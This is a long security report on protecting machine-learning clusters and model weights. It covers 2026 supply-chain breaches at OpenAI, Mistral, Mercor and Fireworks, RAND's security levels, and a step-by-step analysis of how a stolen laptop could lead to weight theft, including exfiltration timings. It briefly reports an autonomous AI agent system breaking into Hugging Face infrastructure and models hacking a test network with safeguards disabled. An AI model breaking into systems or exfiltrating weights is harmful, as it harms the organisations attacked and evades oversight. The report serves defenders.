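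Version 2.52.0 also added token authentication, which makes Ray check every request for a secret token. It was off by default, and the security company VulnCheck published a separate advisory about that default, *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, with a score of 9.3. According to Ray's latest documentation, version 2.59 turns token authentication on by default when a program starts Ray on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters.

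Ray's token keeps outsiders out of a cluster, but everyone who uses the cluster shares it, so Ray can't distinguish between engineers or give some of them fewer rights. The token doesn't expire, and by default Ray stores it unencrypted in the user's home folder, where an infostealer could easily find it. For these reasons, Ray's developers still tell operators to restrict network access as well.

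Some platforms now secure Ray clusters automatically. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its OpenShift AI software that puts every new Ray cluster behind network isolation and a login. Giving each team its own cluster remains the main protection against a compromised colleague.

### Why operators accept some of the risk

An operator could close most of these routes by giving each researcher a private machine and private storage, but researchers would object, with good reason. Sharing lets a colleague read the logs and checkpoints of a training run that fails at night and restart it. It also lets students learn from other people's working job scripts, and it avoids the time and expense of copying a ten-terabyte dataset and storing it twice. A laboratory whose researchers had to request access each time would do less research.

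Staff time is short too. Four or five people built and run the Austrian cluster's software, but their combined hours equal about one and a half full-time jobs. They chose simple tools over Kubernetes partly because they had only about ten services to run. A more isolated design that nobody has time to update could easily be less safe than a simple, well-maintained one.

The "semi-trusted" idea is weak because it concerns people's intentions, and malware on an honest researcher's laptop can let someone else use her account. Suppose each user independently has a 1% chance of having their cluster login stolen in a year. The chance of at least one stolen login is then about 8% for a laboratory server with eight users and about 87% for a cluster with 200. The 1% is invented, but at any similar rate an arrangement that suits eight people becomes hard to justify for 200, even if all of them are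 trustworthy.

Operators can reduce the risk without ending the sharing by giving out fewer accounts. On the Austrian cluster, researchers at partner institutions can use language models over the web with a key, without a cluster account. This is the most popular way to use the system. Someone who stole a key could use up the project's daily and weekly model allowance, but couldn't log in or read anyone's files.

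The same cluster also limits what an intruder gains by breaking into its public website. When a user asks for SSH access or a new project member, the website only records the request. After someone approves it, a separate program inside the cluster makes the change, so the website never holds the credentials needed to make it. An intruder who steals an approver's token can still approve his own request, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

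Giving each job a whole server removes the danger from other users' containers on the same machine. This is wasteful for a small experiment, since a job that needs one GPU would leave seven idle on an eight-GPU server. A large training run fills whole servers anyway, so isolating it wastes almost no capacity. Its checkpoints still go to the shared file system, where the operator has to decide which accounts may read them.

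## What intruders reached at AI companies in 2026

Two package attacks linked to TeamPCP reached AI companies in 2026. The LiteLLM compromise in March led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to several AI laboratories, and malicious TanStack packages infected machines at OpenAI and Mistral in May. All three companies confirmed the intrusions, and none reported losing model weights. In October, however, an intruder reached some customers' weights at a fourth company, Fireworks AI.

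### OpenAI

Almost everything known about the intrusion at OpenAI comes from OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, two days after the malicious packages appeared. The malware infected two employees' devices. The intruders then got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and searched them for credentials. OpenAI confirmed that they took a limited amount of credential material and said they took no other information or code. It found no evidence that they had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

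The affected repositories also held OpenAI's signing certificates. Signing an app lets a computer or phone check who made it, so anyone with OpenAI's signing keys could put the company's name on a malicious copy of ChatGPT. OpenAI lists certificates for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. It doesn't say whether the intruders took them, but it decided to replace them all as a precaution.

OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps before it revoked the old certificate, because revoking it immediately could have stopped Macs from opening genuine copies. Until then, it relied on notarisation, Apple's check of Mac software distributed outside the App Store. It worked with Apple and other platform providers to prevent new notarisations under the old certificate, so a Mac would block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning.

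After the Axios attack in March, OpenAI began to give its machines, in stages, a release-age delay and software that checks where new packages come from. Six weeks later, the two devices still didn't have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented them from downloading the malicious package. That is plausible for the delay, since the malicious versions were brand new. A provenance check alone would probably have let them through, because the TanStack packages had valid attestations.

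The two employees probably worked on websites or apps rather than training models, since TanStack is for web interfaces and their repositories contained app certificates. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the same malware would have found on the machine of someone who trains models.

### Mistral

At Mistral, the attack also spread to the company's customers. Mistral (2026) found that a developer's device was involved and that the self-spreading malware had led to compromised versions of its SDK, the set of customer libraries that includes mistralai. Nine compromised versions appeared on npm and one on PyPI, and those on each registry stayed up for roughly three hours during the night of 11 May.

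The npm versions did nothing because they called a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version worked only on Linux, where it fetched a credential stealer named after Hugging Face's transformers library. Training clusters and automated build systems were exposed because nearly all of them run Linux.

Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May and reported no impact on its "global infrastructure". Its advisory didn't mention stolen code, but Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes a forum post in which TeamPCP advertised about 450 internal repositories, totalling 5 gigabytes, for $25,000. The group promised to sell the archive to only one buyer and threatened to publish it if nobody paid within a week. The post included no samples that anyone could check.

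Mistral then told the press that the intruders had compromised a codebase management system. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports Mistral's statement that the affected data was not part of the core code repositories and that the intruders had not compromised its hosted services, user data or research environments. The compromise of the codebase management system is hard to reconcile with the advisory, unless Mistral doesn't count that system as infrastructure or learned more after it wrote the advisory.

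Mistral didn't define "core" either. TeamPCP's list included names such as mistral-inference-internal and mistral-finetune-internal, which sound important, but the names don't show what the repositories contain. The list also included xformers, the name of a public library from Meta, so some of the 450 repositories may be copies of code that anyone can download. Even if no intruder entered the research environments, the stolen repositories could include code that researchers run there.

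TeamPCP probably did take real code. MITRE's catalogue of hacking groups lists Mistral's source code among the group's thefts, but it cites another publication and so adds little independent support. A later offer to sell the code is more informative. On 17 September someone again advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum, and Mistral denied any intrusion, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026). *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on sale looked a lot like the May leak. If it was the same code, Mistral's denial could be true and the seller could still have the genuine files.

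The September sale came three weeks after police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being core members of TeamPCP. Australian police estimate that the group's victims include more than 1,000 organisations and over half a million users whose credentials it stole, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026).

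The archive probably contained no large model. Even a 14-gigabyte model, small enough to run on a laptop, is nearly three times the size of everything TeamPCP was selling. The group advertised code for training and running models, but no weights. That omission is better evidence than Mistral's denial, because TeamPCP was trying to attract a buyer and would surely have mentioned any weights it had.

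### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise. Mercor didn't say whether the malware had run on an engineer's laptop, a server, an automated build system or somewhere else.

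An extortion gang called Lapsus$ said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about this. Researchers at Wiz thought that TeamPCP had begun to work with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ got in. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that Lapsus$ chose Mercor deliberately. If so, Lapsus$ picked out a victim worth extorting after TeamPCP had stolen credentials in bulk.

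The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The recordings and documents, over 70% of the total, would hardly help a rival laboratory train a model, but their theft is serious for the people in them. Plaintiffs in a class action say the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

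The material that worried Mercor's customers takes up much less space. A laboratory that orders training data has to explain what it wants. Suppose it asks for 2,000 difficult tax questions, with a marking guide that takes off half the points if an answer overlooks a missing document. Anyone who reads the order learns that the laboratory's model is weak at tax law, what the laboratory considers a good answer, and what the next version will probably do better. According to The Next Web, the breach may have exposed criteria for selecting data, labelling protocols and training strategies. A supplier holds such instructions from several competing laboratories, so an intruder who breaks into it may learn about all of them.

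No company has confirmed that the intruders took any of these instructions. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report cited by The Next Web, but made no public statement. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. Meta's pause shows that it thought the risk was real, but it may have paused before anyone knew what was in the stolen files.

According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders used information from the Mercor breach to get into Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. They could use the model but did not get its weights. Anthropic can block unauthorised users, but it couldn't recall a copy of the weights.

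### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI | Mistral | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | TanStack, through two employees' devices | TanStack, with one developer's device involved | LiteLLM; the first infected machine is not public |
| What the company confirmed | Theft of some credentials from internal repositories that also held signing certificates | Malicious SDK versions and a compromised codebase management system | A breach |
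| What the attackers claimed | No public claim known | 450 repositories, 5 GB | Up to 4 TB, including source code and databases |
| Possible harm to others | Fake apps signed as OpenAI's | Credential theft from customers who installed the SDK | Exposure of contractors' documents and laboratories' instructions |
| What limited the damage | Isolated devices, new credentials, blocked notarisation | Removal of the packages after about three hours | Mercor says only that it acted promptly |
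| Model weights | OpenAI found no compromise of its intellectual property | Attackers didn't claim any | Attackers didn't claim any |

At both OpenAI and Mistral, the intruders reached stored code through a developer's device. The TanStack malware collected GitHub tokens automatically, so code was the easiest target to reach. Finding a checkpoint would probably have required someone to explore by hand, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had come back to do so.

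### Fireworks AI and Cursor

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which helps more than 10,000 customers train and run models. On 6 October, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials. The company first reported that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs, and said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). On 9 November, it reported that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

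"Incomplete" could mean that the models' training hadn't finished or that the intruder reached only parts of the files. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bulletin, translates it as "unfinished". A checkpoint from late in training is a working model, sometimes nearly as good as the final one, but a model with half its layers missing can't produce sensible answers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks wrote that the breach "impacted" the models, a word that leaves open whether the intruder copied them. Many customers use Fireworks for openly available models, so the weights may well have been adapted versions of those.

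Another intrusion followed within three weeks. Someone broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and, on 24 October, used that access to run an unauthorised job on Fireworks' development machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intrusion exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected it the same day, according to 杨, and later moved some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection.

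Fireworks links the attacks to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, so the attackers may have come across the weights while looking for keys. Fireworks hasn't said how they first obtained its internal credentials. An infected laptop is one possibility, but the case can't be counted as a developer-targeted intrusion that reached weights until Fireworks explains how the attackers got in.

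Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the Fireworks breach led to the altered Claude Code extension in its marketplace. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area with records of coding-agent sessions, some of which it used for training. The key was read-only, but a few of the records still contained credentials. These let the intruder into other services that Cursor used, and he found archived source code, support emails and more credentials. He used one of the stolen credentials to replace the extension.

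The intruder never got into the system Cursor uses to ship its product, because Cursor keeps that code on a separate hosting service. Cursor also found no exposure of its release signing keys. OpenAI had kept its signing certificates in repositories that two infected devices could access, and had to re-sign all its apps.

In July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and service credentials, according to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In September security researchers used Claude to get into OpenAI's GitHub repository, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026). Neither of these two incidents involved a known package attack or a report of stolen weights.

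### What company statements can establish

Companies have little to gain from inventing a breach, so their admissions are usually reliable. OpenAI, for example, admitted that two devices lacked the new settings, which makes the company look slow. A statement that investigators found no evidence of further damage is less reliable, because it depends on which logs they had and how long they looked. OpenAI published its statement within two days of the attack. It had hired an outside forensics firm, but it didn't describe the logs or explain how it had confirmed that the intruders took only credentials.

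Early findings like these can change quickly. Fireworks first found no evidence that intruders had accessed customers' models, then confirmed a month later that they had. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a similar change at Notion, a software company that uses Fireworks. On 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which Notion found to contain only synthetic test data. By 8 November, the affected data was known to include transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI. Cursor's first notice, *Security notice* of 29 October, was about the altered extension, and the company described the stolen source code and emails two weeks later.

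Sometimes the victim doesn't know about an intrusion. The security company CrowdSec (2026) learned on 16 September that someone had taken its private source code in May. Until then, it could truthfully have said that it had no evidence of a theft. Stolen credentials make an intrusion more likely to go unnoticed because the intruder looks like a legitimate user. According to David, Uber's alerts didn't go off in October when someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read Uber drivers' licence data.

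Denials that refer to "core repositories" or "production systems" are less precise than they sound, because each company decides what those terms include. A laboratory could give a much more useful answer about weights by listing the accounts that could read its checkpoints, stating how far back its access logs go, and reporting whether an unusual amount of data had left the storage where the checkpoints are kept. None of the statements from OpenAI, Mistral or Fireworks gives these details, perhaps because they would also help the next intruder.

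Attackers, by contrast, tend to overstate what they stole, since a bigger haul fetches a higher price or a larger ransom. Their claims can still be partly right. CrowdSec confirmed a published count of 300 stolen repositories, but more than 130 of them were already public. The number of repositories or terabytes is therefore a poor measure of a company's loss, and samples that outsiders can check are better evidence.

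Some breaches also stay secret. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a company that loses only code or weights may have no duty to tell the public. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties. Press reports made the breach public the following year.

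## The argument that one compromised laptop can lead to model weights

No published case traces a theft of model weights back to an engineer's laptop. Intruders have gone from a laptop to internal source code several times, and the intruder who reached incomplete weights at Fireworks AI got in by a route the company hasn't explained. Judging the argument therefore means checking each of its steps. It has five premises:

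1. An intruder will compromise some engineer's machine.
2. That machine holds, or can obtain, access to the systems that train models.
3. The intruder can extend this access before anyone stops him.
4. Some account or job that he can then control is able to read the weights.
5. He can take out a copy that works.

The argument fails at any company where one of these premises is false, so a defender needs only one effective barrier. But each barrier has to block many different ways around it.

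### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. The report draws on past attacks and interviews with about 30 experts. Four of the methods involve credentials: tricking employees, cracking passwords, finding exposed keys, and using one account to get into others. The list also includes attacks through outside software, such as the fake torchtriton package, and theft of a second, less secure copy of the weights, such as a forgotten checkpoint.

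RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and describes a security level that should stop each one. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on the theft of training methods, uses the same categories.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Some of what it requires for employees' machines and credentials |
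|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Antivirus software, updates within two weeks, a second login factor |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No weights on laptops, hardware security keys for sensitive work |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | No direct read access to weights, even for authorised staff |
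| 4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Stripped-down devices that run only approved applications |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Only software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

RAND meant the levels as a rough guide and considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

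A capable criminal group belongs in the second row when it attacks without a particular target, as TeamPCP did with its malicious packages. Level 2 should therefore stop most such attacks from reaching weights. But once TeamPCP finds an AI company's keys among what it has stolen, it can put much more effort into attacking that company, or sell the keys to someone who will. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders either, and an intruder using an engineer's login looks like an insider. RAND notes that the level 3 measures against insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's device. The step from level 2 to level 3 therefore matters most for the argument about laptops.

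### Compromising an engineer's machine

A large company is close to certain to have a compromised laptop at some point. In May 2026, the TanStack malware infected machines at OpenAI and Mistral, and a week later a GitHub employee installed a malicious version of Nx Console. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated attacks through exposed credentials or outside software as feasible even for amateurs. Suppose each employee has a 1-in-500 chance of running malware in a given year. A company with 1,000 employees then has about an 86% chance of at least one infection that year.

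However, the infected machine will usually belong to someone without access to weights, as was probably the case at OpenAI. If only 50 of the 1,000 employees work with weights, the chance that malware reaches at least one of them is about 10% a year.

Intruders can improve these odds by choosing their victims, as the fake recruiters do. They can also start with the laptop of someone outside the training team, such as a web developer. That laptop gives them access to the staff directory and internal chat, which show who trains models. If the developer can change a tool that the whole company uses, the intruders can add code to it that the training team will run.

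Laboratories can make infection less likely by letting employees' machines run only approved programs, one of more than 100 security controls Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This control would block a separately downloaded trojan like the one in the Axios attack. It probably wouldn't block the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, because their code ran inside Python, which a machine-learning team has to approve.

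### Getting from the machine to the training systems

An intruder on an engineer's laptop can use the SSH keys and cloud credentials stored on it to start jobs on the cluster. The best precedent in RAND's list is the 2022 breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager. The intruder exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the software's developer had fixed it. The intruder then recorded the employee's password as it was typed and used it to reach some of LastPass's most sensitive material. According to LastPass, only four engineers had the keys the intruder needed, so restricting access didn't prevent the theft and instead showed the intruder whom to target.

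Many compromised machines don't bring an attacker any closer to the weights, though. In its scoring, RAND doesn't count running code on a random company device with no useful permissions as a step towards them.

A company can also make stolen credentials much less useful. At level 2, an engineer has to use a hardware security key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever more than a minute has passed since the key was last used.

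Malware that stays on the laptop can get around a security-key check without logging in. If it changes a training script just before the engineer touches her key and submits the job, she approves the intruder's code, which then runs on the cluster under her account. To prevent this, the company would have to check the job itself, for example by running only code that a second person has reviewed. Requiring review would be very hard on researchers who submit twenty small experiments a day.

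### Extending access before anyone notices

Intruders have moved fast in the cases with a known timeline. At Nx, the intruder was using a stolen token within a minute of the infection, and at GitHub the intruder seems to have copied thousands of private repositories in less than a day. Many research clusters also have weak barriers between users.

AI is making this kind of work cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

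The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. OpenAI says that with safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

An amateur in RAND's table could easily afford fifty dollars. RAND's categories are based on the assumption that skill is scarce and expensive, and a model that can break into a hardened network by itself undermines that assumption if attackers can get one without safeguards. But the test is no evidence that an intruder, human or AI, can extend their access *before detection*, because nobody was trying to detect the models.

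Detection is the best reason to doubt this premise. An intruder who has to search for the weights will open folders and try logins that the engineer never uses. At level 3, RAND recommends automatic alerts for unusual behaviour. It also recommends decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access. Anyone who opens the file triggers an alarm. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective. Decoys seem most useful against intruders who try everything they find, and much less so against someone who has read the team's chat and knows where the real checkpoints are.

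A company can also slow an intruder down by delaying code changes. At level 4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles weights takes effect, so that several people have time to see it. Without this delay, an intruder with access to two engineers' accounts could propose a change and approve it overnight, much as LiteLLM's intruder did with a release in October.

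### Finding an account or job that can read the weights

A training job has to load the latest checkpoint and save the next one, so at least one account on the cluster can always read the weights, and usually more than one can. RAND notes that many ordinary research tools, including popular software for debugging models, need full access to the weights. Leftover checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies create more places where an intruder might find them.

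Laboratories can require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, and Anthropic says it requires two. This is a serious obstacle for an intruder who has taken over one engineer's account and requests access himself.

Two-person approval may not stop an intruder from using a job that already has permission. Suppose two people approve a training run that imports dozens of outside packages, all of which execute with the run's access to the checkpoints. If an intruder has put a malicious `.pth` file in the shared software environment, his code can read the weights as soon as the job starts Python, without his requesting access. The protection depends a good deal on whether approvals cover a person, a job or the exact code that the job runs, which Anthropic doesn't explain.

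RAND deals with this at level 3 by asking that any code with access to the weights use as little outside code as possible, and only code that is well established. That is hard to do with PyTorch. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail the strict software review it recommends at level 4, because they have so many dependencies.

A better solution is to stop people and ordinary jobs from reading the weights at all, and have them use the model through an interface that is difficult to abuse. A server that answers customers, for example, only needs to accept and return text. For researchers who adapt a model, RAND proposes one interface that takes in numbers representing the input and returns the results of the model's last layer, and another that carries the corrections used in training. These interfaces need careful design, because a function that returns any single weight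 on request would let an intruder copy the whole model by calling it once for each weight.

RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, no more than 50 work with them freely on an isolated network, and no more than 20 copy them. Its experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

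Laboratories have published little about separating research from the rest of the company. Anthropic's announcement mentions "secure computing environments" that hold its weights, but doesn't specify whether everyday research happens on a separate network. The announcement dates from May 2025, and the controls may have changed a lot since then. Anthropic says in an accompanying report that the controls are meant to stop non-state attackers, and that their first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

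### Taking out a usable copy

Large models are slow to copy over a limited connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a server, takes about 4.4 hours. If the company limits the data leaving its protected network to 10 megabits per second, the copy takes about 18.5 days. The last column of the table uses a much stricter limit that RAND gives as an example for a server on which researchers run their own code.

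| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model, two bytes per weight | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 570 years |
| The same model at four bits per weight | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| Seven-billion-weight model, two bytes per weight | 14 GB | 1.9 minutes | 3.1 hours | 4 years |
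| Source code | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 17 months |
| Notes on a training method | 100 KB | Under a second | Under a second | 15 minutes |

Egress limits therefore protect large models far better than they protect code. At 10 megabits per second, copying the full model takes more than two weeks, which gives a security team time to notice, but an intruder could copy 5 gigabytes of code in just over an hour. The code probably isn't behind the limit anyway, since engineers keep it on their laptops.

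The second row shows why a company shouldn't base its limit on the size of the original files. An intruder can round each weight to four bits, and the model will still work fairly well. Free tools can do this, but the intruder would have to run them on the company's machines, where someone might notice the job. Some large models also consist of many partly separate sections, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous if stolen. It advises companies to assume that the useful part is no more than a tenth of the full size. Sending a tenth of 2 terabytes at 10 megabits per second takes less than two days.

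The limit also has to apply to the whole protected network. If it applies to each machine separately, an intruder who controls 20 machines can send out data at a combined 200 megabits per second and copy the full model in about 22 hours.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a laboratory using this defence, though in May 2025 it described its egress controls as preliminary. The controls were meant to reveal unusual traffic so that the company could block it. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limit on outbound traffic low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, but it didn't publish the limit. It said it also benefited from having to find out what data was leaving its systems and why when it set up the controls.

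RAND's experts disagreed about egress limits too. Some thought them extremely useful and easy enough to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A company sometimes has to send 2 terabytes out, for instance when it starts serving a model from a new data centre. An intruder who can imitate such a transfer avoids the limit altogether, so RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such transfer.

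Once the weights are stolen, using them is comparatively easy. The thief needs to know the model's design, which he can often work out from the weights or find in stolen code. At four bits per weight, a trillion-weight model fits in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. At $3 to $4 an hour for each GPU, renting that server would cost roughly $24 to $32 an hour.

### How the steps combine

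Even if every step is plausible, the whole chain may be unlikely. Suppose an intruder has compromised an engineer's laptop, and each of the four remaining steps has an even chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. With these invented odds, the intruder has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the weights. If the same company suffers ten such intrusions over several years, and they are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the weights is about 48%.

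Ten intrusions at one company wouldn't really be independent, because all ten intruders face the same defences. If a strict egress limit stops one of them, it will probably stop the others. If the company has forgotten a checkpoint on an open server, the first competent intruder may find it. How the company stores its weights therefore matters more than exactly how many laptops intruders compromise. Two kinds of workplace are particularly hard to protect.

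### A researcher who needs checkpoints

Some researchers study how a model works internally, which they can't do through an interface that returns only text. If such a researcher can download checkpoints, the last three steps of the argument require little more than malware on her laptop.

RAND suggests letting an engineer run any code on a protected server but limiting the data that comes back to about 1 gigabyte a month. An intruder who took over the engineer's account and used the whole quota for theft would need 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to copy a trillion-weight model at four bits per weight.

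Under the quota, she would have to do her analysis on the server and take out only the results. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per word, saving them all for a 1,000-word text, at two bytes per number, takes 2 gigabytes, or two months' quota. She could usually work this way, since a gigabyte is enough for 5,000 charts of 200 kilobytes each. But she would have to wait for the server every time she wanted to look at the data in a new way.

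RAND's example numbers also need adjusting. It suggests up to 50 accounts with such a quota, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year. That is 60% of a one-terabyte model, but RAND elsewhere gives 1% a year as an example of an overall limit. An intruder is unlikely to control all 50 accounts but might control the system that assigns the quotas, so a single limit on the whole server would be safer.

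For work that doesn't fit within any quota, RAND proposes a room of computers with no outside connection, where researchers can use the weights freely but can't bring in phones or storage devices. An infected laptop outside the room then can't reach the weights. The room is expensive and rules out working from home, so few companies would choose it for more than a small group.

These measures let the researcher use the model without giving her laptop the ability to copy it, and they don't require anyone to distrust her. The argument holds at companies where a laptop that can use the model can also copy it. Many companies work this way because downloading a checkpoint is the easiest way to start.

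### A small laboratory with weights in ordinary cloud storage

Suppose a company with ten engineers has trained a model with 70 billion weights. It keeps the weights in a 140-gigabyte file in ordinary cloud storage, and every engineer has a cloud key that can read the file.

In this case, an intruder who steals any of the ten keys can skip most of the steps in the argument and download the model directly from the cloud provider. He doesn't need to enter the cluster, move to another account or find a compute job with access. The file never passes through the company's own network, so that network can't slow the download. At 1 gigabit per second, the download takes about 19 minutes. At nine cents a gigabyte, a typical charge for data leaving cloud storage, it adds less than $13 to the company's bill, an increase the company is unlikely to notice.

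Encryption doesn't help much if the provider automatically decrypts the file for anyone with a valid key, as is common. Requiring approval from two people would also be hard at a company where only one person may be awake when a training run fails.

The company can still fix the worst of this in an afternoon. It can set the storage to accept requests only from its own private cloud network, so that a key copied to another computer doesn't work. It can keep the weights in a separate cloud account that engineers don't use every day, and let training jobs read them through temporary credentials. It can also log every download, which some providers don't do by default. An intruder would then have to run code inside the company's cloud network and send the weights out from there, where the company can limit the transfer speed.

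That would bring the company closer to RAND's level 2. Level 3 would be much harder, because it calls for keeping the weights in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that no other organisation shares, and for a security team of at least two dozen people. RAND suspected that level 4 was impossible with standard cloud services. It advises small organisations to use existing security products, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws.

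The argument that one compromised laptop can lead to model weights is strongest at small companies, but their weights are often the least valuable. Many of these companies adapt a model that anyone can download, so a thief would gain only their adjustments. The worrying exception is a young company that trains a powerful model of its own before it has hired anyone to protect it.

### Whether methods are the easier prize

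An intruder on an engineer's laptop may do serious damage without taking the weights, because he can steal what the company knows about training models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge algorithmic insights. It includes model designs, ways of preparing data, training techniques and ways of making a finished model run faster.

Methods are much easier to steal than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Much of the code is on the laptops, so an intruder who compromises one has usually already reached some of the methods. As the transfer times show, no practical egress limit will stop him from sending them out. A page of notes might be enough. Participants in the workshop behind the RAND report said that a stranger could learn the main idea of the transformer, the design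 behind modern language models, by overhearing a phone call.

Stolen methods can also be worth more than any single model, since stolen weights give the thief only one model, which slowly goes out of date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

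Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a laboratory's private methods are eight months ahead of a rival's, the rival could steal all of them and match the performance of a $100 million training run for about $50 million.

The rival saves that money only if it can afford the training run, which is the main reason to doubt that methods are worth more than weights to most intruders. A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use stolen methods, but can run stolen weights on one rented server. TeamPCP asked only $25,000 for 450 repositories that it said came from Mistral, a tiny amount for a company's entire know-how. Perhaps the code wasn't very revealing, or perhaps the group couldn't reach the few buyers who could have used it. A state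 or a competing laboratory would recognize the value of the methods much more clearly.

Such a buyer can also learn a competitor's methods by hiring its staff, bribing someone or listening to conversations at a conference. The RAND workshop's participants consistently ranked human sources above all other threats to methods. Securing laptops would therefore close only one of many routes to methods, but it would close one of the few routes to weights that a criminal group could afford.

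Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 ways to steal methods, most of which also apply to stealing weights, and five corresponding security levels. Several of their level 3 measures apply directly to how machine-learning engineers work: checking outside packages, pinning their versions, and cloning other people's repositories in a separate environment. At level 4 they would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, which would be hard on teams that depend on them.

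Their central recommendation is to give each person access only to the methods they need. This conflicts with how many laboratories work, since researchers often get ideas by reading other teams' code. Restricting access would still considerably limit the damage from one infected laptop, because a token stolen from it would open only the few repositories the laptop's owner works on.

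## Whether machine-learning work is more exposed than other software work

People who call machine-learning engineers unusually exposed may mean that intruders attack them more often, that their habits make an attack more likely to succeed, or that a successful attack on them reaches more valuable things. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, only the third applies to a careful engineer who has read access to her company's best checkpoint, while a student who runs every new repository on a laptop that holds nothing but coursework is exposed only in the second sense.

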